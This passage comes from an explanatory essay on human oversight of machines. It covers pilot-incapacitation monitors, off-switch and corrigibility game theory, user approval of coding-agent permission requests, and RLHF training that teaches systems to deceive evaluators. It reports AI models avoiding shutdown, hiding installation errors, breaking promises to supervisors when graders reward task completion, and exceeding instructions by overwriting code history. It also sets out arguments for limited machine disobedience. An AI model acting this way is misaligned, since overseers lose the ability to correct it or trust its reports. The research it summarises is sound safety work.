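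At present, the second pilot watches for signs that the other is incapacitated. Pilots learn to suspect a problem if a colleague fails to respond properly to two messages, according to *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024). They easily notice a seizure or a collapse, but may miss subtle incapacitation, in which lack of oxygen, fatigue or depression slows a colleague's reactions and impairs their judgment. In a 1971 simulator study, detecting subtle incapacitation took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 1.5 minutes.

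Sensors would have to replace that colleague. The 2024 report examines heart, brain, eye and skin measurements and concludes that no single instrument can detect every aspect of incapacitation. A missing heartbeat is a clear sign, but a disturbed signal can look the same. A sensitive monitor produces many false warnings, while a stricter one may need several minutes to reliably detect that a pilot is asleep or dead. Medical incapacitation occurs at most 0.45 times per million flight hours, so a monitor with one false alarm every 1,000 hours would produce more than 2,000 false alarms for each real case.

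A simpler method is to check whether the pilot is doing anything. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" when nobody has touched certain switches or the radio for a set time. A healthy pilot may have little to do during the cruise, so failing to answer the message is much stronger evidence of a problem than inactivity alone.

After detection, the autopilot would have to keep the aircraft safe while the other pilot woke up and took over. In the study's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) say that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, long enough for an airliner flying at 900 km/h to cover 525 kilometres. Their simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants.

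A pilot flying alone also has nobody to catch mistakes. In another of the study's experiments, one pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin first chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error after the resting pilot returned.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", and it put incapacitation monitoring first among the areas needing attention. This leaves open whether a new cockpit could be safe enough. The study could not assess some planned support systems because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. In their commentary *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), aviation doctors Simons, Maher and colleagues consider sensors for incapacitation either unavailable or not reliable enough at present.

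EASA has moved its target for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). Meanwhile, it is preparing requirements for "smart cockpit" technology, including alertness monitoring, in ordinary two-pilot operations.

### Time, certainty and the power to override

| | Fighter close to the ground | Car with an unresponsive driver | Airliner with one pilot awake |
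|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Less than a second | Seconds | Usually minutes |
| What the machine has to judge | Whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground | Whether the driver is attentive and able to respond | Whether the pilot is fit to fly |
| Certainty | High, if the map and sensors are correct | Moderate for gaze, low for attention | Low, especially for subtle incapacitation |
| Reversibility | Control returns after the pull-up | A warning is harmless, but a stop in traffic can cause a collision | Waking the other pilot costs rest, and a diversion is expensive |
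| Who can override | The pilot, who can switch the system off | The driver, who can take over or turn off the distraction warning | The pilot on duty, by responding, and the other pilot once awake |

The machine with the least time to act has the most certain output because it predicts the path of an aircraft, while the other two have to assess a person. One advantage of having more time is that the machine can prompt the operator to respond.

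Suppose an airliner's monitor raises an alarm when the odds are 2,000 to 1 that the pilot is fine. The machine then sends a message that a healthy pilot misses 1% of the time and an incapacitated pilot always misses. If the pilot doesn't answer, the odds that the pilot is fine fall to 20 to 1. After a second unanswered message, the odds are 5 to 1 that the pilot is incapacitated, or an 83% chance. This assumes that the two misses are independent, but a healthy pilot whose headset had failed might miss both.

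Asking for a response can detect an operator who is unable to give one, but not an operator who responds and is still unfit. International guidance on incapacitation warns of pilots who are disoriented or obstinate but can still move and speak. A pilot in that state could answer every message and cancel every warning. Auto GCAS can save a disoriented pilot who has left it on, because it does not need to detect whether the pilot is thinking clearly. The monitors for cars and airliners would need to detect this in someone who is still responding, which they cannot yet do reliably.

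## Deciding whether to follow an order, question it or ask first

An operator may give an order that the machine's model classifies as a mistake. The machine must then choose whether to follow the order, question it or ignore it. Before it acts, it faces a similar choice between going ahead and first giving the operator a chance to say no. Researchers have studied both choices with a small mathematical game.

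### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose only aim is to benefit the person it serves. The machine is considering one action but does not know how much it is worth to the person, who does. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

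Suppose a drone's software has to choose whether to make a low pass for a better image. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the pass is worth +6 to the operator and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −8, perhaps because the pass could give away the drone's position.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4

Waiting for an operator who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6

Waiting is better by 3.2, the expected harm that the operator prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Waiting helps because the operator's choice gives the machine new information. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would not have this benefit.

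Real operators make mistakes. If the operator judges correctly with probability q, whether the pass is good or bad, then

value of waiting = q × 0.6 × 6 − (1 − q) × 0.4 × 8 = 6.8q − 3.2

Waiting is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 0.4, only if q is above about 0.53. A machine that puts q at 0.5 because its monitor rates the operator as exhausted will act alone. If q is really 0.9, waiting would have been worth 2.92, so acting alone loses 2.52.

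An estimate that the operator is tired or unskilled can thus remove the machine's reason to defer, even if its only aim is to help. This could easily happen with the workload monitor described earlier. Suppose operators judge correctly 90% of the time under normal workload and 50% of the time when overloaded. A machine that treats every alarm as true will act alone after each one. But only 32% of that monitor's alarms were true, so the operator's average accuracy after an alarm is about 77%. Waiting is then still worth about 2.05, so a machine that allowed for false alarms would keep waiting.

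In this example, the machine loses less by trusting the operator too much than by trusting them too little. If the operator is only guessing, waiting is worth 0.2, just 0.2 less than acting alone. The balance changes as the machine becomes more confident about the action.

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Operator accuracy below which the machine acts alone | Gain from waiting for an operator who is right 90% of the time |
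|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 53% | 2.52 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 75% | 0.96 |
| 95% | 5.30 | 93% | −0.21 |
| 99% | 5.86 | 99% | −0.52 |

A machine that is 95% sure it is right will overrule an operator who is right 90% of the time. This slightly improves the average result if the machine's confidence is justified, but loses the 2.52 shown in the first row if the machine is actually right only 60% of the time.

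Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P(the operator overrules the machine)

Here r is the average rate at which the operator's chance of approving rises with the action's value, so it measures how well their decisions follow their interests. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the operator overruled it at random. The case for waiting is stronger when the machine is uncertain or the operator has good judgment.

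A machine made extremely unsure of itself would always wait, but it could not tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

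### The case for limited disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has already received an order. In its model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot uses the history of orders to learn what the person cares about. The robot then either obeys or does what it estimates the person would prefer.

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the best robot will sometimes disobey and will do better on average. Its advantage is eventually larger when the person is less rational, since there are more mistakes to correct, but it also takes longer to appear because that person's orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

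The proof assumes that the robot knows which features the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues tested some robots that were missing some of these features and others that had irrelevant extra ones. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

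Suppose a drone's software considers only time and fuel, and the operator orders a detour to keep noise away from a school. Neither factor explains the order, so the software classifies it as an error. If the software also considered noise, along with several factors the operator did not care about, it would have more ways to explain the detour.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and calculates how often it would have followed an order on first seeing it if it had used its own method to decide. A properly specified robot of the kind they tested should nearly always have followed such orders. If the rate is low, the model probably lacks something, so the robot keeps obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for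 now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### When the machine's own model is wrong

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the off-switch result fails when people most need an off switch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. It will then take the risky action even if the person orders it to shut down. The error and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use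 the machine at all.

If programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action first and shut the machine down if it disobeys. The average result is then +0.9. But a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down would make a machine that works properly shut down too. If the reward only matches what the machine would lose by shutting down, even a tiny gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

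Carey also found a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a bug makes the machine treat two actions as the same one and always perform the worse of them. The machine will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing every time. If the better action is to shut down, the machine could ignore that order forever.

Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

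A comment published with *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later Alignment Forum post, replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but some methods require people to get more right than others. Deference in the off-switch game depends on the machine's whole account of what people value, while Carey's module would depend on far less code.

### Unequal information and misheard answers

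The original game assumes that the operator knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely.

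| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person should approve only when the computer runs version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So a machine can get the best results by sometimes acting without asking the operator, even when the operator reasons perfectly.

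The assistant would do better still if it could tell the operator which code it has. The operator would then make every decision and approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. But in some games, partial measures, such as giving the person more information or allowing a limited message, make the best strategy less deferential.

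A later paper, Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), weakens other assumptions. Neth considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely for the booking, which gives a 90% chance that she will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly rational Alice first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. On these figures, if the chance of mishearing is e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than booking at once when e exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that some machines may not value an answer at all. For example, a machine designed to be especially wary of worst cases may avoid information that could mislead it.

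Repeated decisions create another difficulty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine learns that the action was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better. Adding a "wait" command solves this problem. The person can then reject one action without ending the work, so an order to shut down means that nothing else is worth trying. According to the post, machines that fail in this way usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

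In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines still defer to their operators when several machines interact. If each machine expects the others to act without asking, waiting for its own operator puts it at a disadvantage.

### Authority that does not depend on competence

In all these games, the operator's word is evidence about what is good for the operator, and it can be outweighed. The machine that is 95% sure its action is good, with an operator who is right 90% of the time, should lower its estimate to 68% if the operator says no. The action is still worth 1.5 on average, so a machine that simply maximises expected value would ask, hear the refusal and go ahead.

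Another view is that a machine must obey an order to stop because of who gave it, however the machine rates that person's judgment. The main argument for this view follows from Carey's example. People most urgently need to stop a machine when its model is wrong, but a machine with a wrong model may also misjudge the operator's competence. It will then see a justified order to stop as an incompetent person's mistake.

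People may also be entitled to make poor choices. Alice, for example, can turn down a hotel she would have enjoyed. If a machine's obedience depends on its current estimate of its operators, they cannot know in advance whether it will obey them. They would have to monitor that estimate as well as the machine's work.

A fixed rule could deal with the obvious objection, the toddler in the car. The car's owner can decide beforehand which passengers may stop it, much as a company decides who may fly its drones. That rule depends on a person's role and does not change if they look tired on camera. The F-16's collision avoidance system also follows a fixed rule, whatever the pilot's state.

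Drunk drivers and disoriented pilots are harder cases. A machine with fixed rules will sometimes obey someone it should not, and some people will be hurt. A machine that relied on its estimates of the operator's workload and fitness would prevent some of those injuries but cause others by ignoring people who were right. Which approach does less harm depends on how good the estimates are. Current estimates are unreliable, so there is a strong case for obeying an authorised operator's order to stop, provided that designers define a safe way to stop.

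Building a machine that reliably accepts such orders is also difficult. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets three requirements: the machine shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when this sets back their own goals.

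A machine's low estimate of its operator's reliability can still be a good reason to query an order. Suppose 10% of a tired operator's orders are mistakes that each cause 8 units of harm, and asking for confirmation leads the operator to correct half of them. Asking then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.4 units of harm per order, so it is worthwhile if the interruption causes less harm than that. The operator keeps the final decision. If the order is an emergency stop, the machine should stop first and ask afterwards.

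### When a question is worth asking

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a machine should ask before acting:

ask if (expected value with the answer − value of the best choice without it) > cost of interrupting

In the drone example, asking an operator who is right 90% of the time gains 2.52, so the software should ask unless the interruption loses more than that. If the software is already 80% sure, the gain falls to 0.96. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. The robot would almost never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

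*The Oversight Game* (2025) builds this trade-off into training, where the machine learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case in which the person always checks and can only permit the action or shut the machine down.

Each question uses up some of the operator's attention, which can make later answers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and shows, in a model rather than a study of people, that a system that asks more often can be less safe. In the model, a system does best by asking about less than everything.

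### How people answer software agents

The best evidence on asking first comes from software agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with tools such as email, web browsers and command lines. Many ask the user to approve each risky step.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't show that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

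An experiment in the August article tests attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, but that does not explain why the refusal rate fell during the session.

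These figures show how a system could stop more dangerous commands by asking the user about fewer commands overall. Suppose 100 commands include five dangerous ones, spread evenly. If the user refuses 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest, asking about every command stops an average of 0.55 dangerous ones. A filter that sends the user only 20 requests, including four of the five dangerous commands, stops an average of 0.68. Both results are poor, so a designer would need to improve the questions as well as ask fewer.

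Code reviewers show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The paper attributes the change to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. The typical change stayed the same size, but size is only a rough guide to how much scrutiny a change needs.

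Some users stop answering altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a script may show only the script's name.

People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they still show that users read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most requests in current products show a single line of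 raw code.

Plain descriptions solve only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model decided some cases and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

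| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| Model decides some actions | 54% | 10.0 |
| User sets rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

The third group did worst mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Its result differed reliably from the first group's after correction for multiple tests, but not from the second group's. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, because it postpones a decision that people often make badly later. The study used a single short simulation with no real money or data, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the third group instead of at random.

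### Supervising without approving each step

A fall in refusals may also mean that people have changed how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

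Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. More frequent interruptions are consistent with active supervision, but they could also mean that an agent running without approvals makes more mistakes that someone has to interrupt. The data do not show how many harmful actions users missed. Bainbridge's warning about people who only watch also applies to these users.

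Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This roughly fits the asking rule, since harder tasks usually involve more uncertainty. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The company studied only its own products and used Claude to classify the interactions.

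### Can predicted approval replace approval?

If people answer carelessly, a machine might do better to predict their answers than to ask. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. They built a model that learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of similar people. It predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% in the cases where it was most confident. With no history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries raised it by 10.8%.

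Claude Code's auto mode already uses a related method, in which a second model decides whether each risky command may go ahead. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

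In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' refusals would therefore have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

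An earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such signals "approval-shaped evidence".

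An automated reviewer can be better than an inattentive person at spotting dangerous commands, but that doesn't mean predicted approval can replace actual approval. In the off-switch game, waiting is valuable because the operator has information the machine lacks. If the drone's software predicts the operator's answer only from its own estimates, it will predict "yes", because it already estimates that the low pass is more likely good than bad. It will then make the pass and get 0.4 on average. It cannot reach 3.6 without learning whether the pass is actually good or bad. A separate reviewer helps only if it has different information or judges the same information better.

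Past clicks are also a poor record of what people want. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "yes" is 97% accurate but never blocks a request. A predictor trained on those clicks could learn to reproduce the users' fatigue. Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking study participants about their preferences, but found that they still often granted too much or too little access.

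An agent that correctly predicts its user would approve an action still doesn't have the user's permission. Someone who has approved ten purchases may have a reason to refuse the eleventh, and an agent that acts on its prediction gives them no chance to say so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Checking a command against the user's instructions maintains this separation better than predicting whether the user would approve it.

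Predictions about the operator are safer as a reason to ask than as a reason not to ask. If a model predicts that the operator would refuse, asking takes little effort and may prevent harm. If it predicts approval, the machine can reasonably skip the question when the action is easy to undo. Suppose the drone's low pass could be reversed, so that a bad outcome had a value of −1 instead of −8. Acting at once would then have an expected value of 3.2, and even a perfect answer from the operator would add only 0.4.

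## Systems that learn how their supervisors judge them

Designers deliberately built the operator models described so far. A system can also develop an operator model that nobody planned if its training rewards whatever its evaluators approve of, because it earns more reward when it predicts their approval better.

The best-known training of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use for chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method uses people's approval as a measure of quality, but they may approve of a worse output when they cannot see or understand everything that matters.

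### When the worse result gets the higher rating

Suppose an operator asks a drone's software for a map of a search area and rates the map by what they expect it to be worth. The software can deliver either a blurred map of the whole area, worth 7, or a sharp map in which it has filled gaps in the survey with guesses, worth 2. A sharp map from a complete survey would be worth 10. The operator cannot tell guessed areas from surveyed ones, and thinks a sharp map has a 90% chance of coming from a complete survey.

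Rating of the sharp map: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

| | Actual worth | Operator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred map of the whole area | 7 | 7 |
| Sharp map with guessed areas | 2 | 9.2 |

Under the noisy-rationality model with β = 1, the operator would choose the worse map about 90% of the time, so training on those choices would teach the software to guess.

This can happen even to a careful operator. The 90% figure may be accurate for earlier maps, but it goes out of date as the software learns to fill gaps. If the operator's trust in sharp maps falls below 62.5%, the sharp map's rating drops below 7 and the software gets a higher rating by delivering the blurred one.

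None of this requires the software to represent the operator, since it could learn a habit of making sharp maps. A model of the evaluator becomes more useful as tasks become more varied, because "produce what the evaluator will like" applies to all of them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over habits that happen to earn reward.

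People sometimes prefer a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. This suggests that a developer who trained on those ratings would reward promoting conspiracy theories. The study does not show that training produces such behaviour, because the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

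### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF when a system sees everything and its evaluator sees only part. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the choice as a judgment of what really happened. With enough data, it therefore trains the system to maximise how good its work looks to the evaluator.

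For any piece of work, the evaluator can make one of two errors:

overestimate = max(0, how good it looks − how good it is)

underestimate = max(0, how good it is − how good it looks)

The guessed map has an overestimate of 7.2. Deceptive inflation makes the work look better while increasing the average overestimate. Overjustification reduces the average underestimate at the expense of real value. Both are measured against the best possible behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, the trained system must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

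Their example of inflation is software whose task is to install two packages while an evaluator reads the log. It can skip the second package, install it normally, or install it with error messages hidden. A successful installation looks the same whether or not errors are hidden. A failed one normally leaves an error in the log, but with errors hidden it leaves nothing, so the evaluator cannot tell it from a skipped package. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden failure, software that hides errors gets full credit when the installation succeeds and is penalized little when it fails.

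Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the software can switch on a detailed log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. An evaluator who distrusts silence will teach the software to produce this log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole weekly hour with their adviser on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

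Lang and colleagues then tested whether training would improve if it accounted for the evaluator's limited view, using four versions of these examples and a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, while a version that included the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the software still hid errors. A success looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the software hid errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only a blend of the values of those two outcomes. One of the three cases where the second method worked had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

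They prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values if there is no such ambiguity. When the ambiguity is present, a method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs can infer values that lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people judge AI behavior by features, such as whether code is valid or a story is scary. Few people hold a probability for every sequence of events inside a computer. The paper describes an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it because they thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A training process with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their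 approval to grasping the ball rather than to placing the hand in front of it.

The theory has two equations:

true value = Σ (amount of each feature present) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (amount the person believes is present) × (how much the person values it)

If the features and the person's beliefs are known, the machine can use the second equation to work out what the person values, then use those values in the first equation to evaluate what really happened.

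In one toy example, a reviewer cares about four features of code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample contains a vulnerability that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any sample, the feedback doesn't show how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities, and a machine could conclude that the reviewer likes them. Adding one sample with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice resolves this.

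Suppose the reviewer gives 4 to valid code that appears to have no faults and −6 to valid code with a vulnerability they can see. Validity is then worth 4 and a vulnerability −10, so the machine can correct the score of the sample with the missed vulnerability from 4 to −6. A machine that assumed the reviewer had noticed everything would have two samples with the same features and contradictory scores.

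So the reviewer has to spot each kind of problem sometimes, but not every instance of it. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome. This holds if the features of every outcome are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator has believed they saw. Prior knowledge about the evaluator can also resolve ambiguous feedback. In another example, the evaluator watches from an angle that hides some of the movements of a hand pressing a button. The feedback is ambiguous in general, but the ambiguity disappears if the machine starts with the information that the evaluator does not care which way round the scene is.

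Nobody has an exact list of the features a real person cares about, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model is enough if it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest taking its features from the internal workings of a large AI model. A second version of that model would stand in for the evaluator's more limited understanding. This could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in its training.

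They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt that changes a model's answers may leave its internal features unchanged. They have not tested the proposal. The theory also assumes that value is a simple weighted sum. It further assumes that the machine judging the outcome can read a full record of what happened, which may be unrealistic in a complicated environment.

Both the benefit and the risk depend on knowing what a reviewer will miss. A training process that predicts the reviewer will miss a vulnerability can correct the score from 4 to −6. A system that writes code could use the same prediction to get a 4 for vulnerable code.

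### Evidence from trained systems

Studies had found signs of the risk by 2024. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate the models' answers and programs. They also cite a study by Williams and colleagues as evidence of deceptive behaviour toward evaluators who cannot judge everything.

In newer work, researchers study whether training produces a general tendency to serve the evaluator. This is hard to measure because a system that pursues approval and one that pursues its developers' aims act identically whenever the evaluator approves what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader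 rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, so their work provides only indirect evidence about human supervisors.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. If the copies write different code, the direction of the difference reveals whose preference they follow:

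gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

To check the test, the team ran it on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or the developer's leadership. The test identified the right authority in most cases but did poorly on the model trained to please users.

They then tested four stages of one training run of o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later stages sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later models were not simply responding more to documents in general.

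Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

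The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it may behave differently when it expects no grader.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward its grader's preference. On one coding test, the average shift was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open model and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. For a second open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of attention to graders in other developers' systems. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader, even where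 neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

It is still unclear how general the result is. The rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and o3 is no longer a leading model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. It was a project for a training course, but it is the only independent test among these studies, and it suggests that such training does not always produce reward-seeking. Developers would need to know which features of the training make the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

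### Preferences that the machine can change

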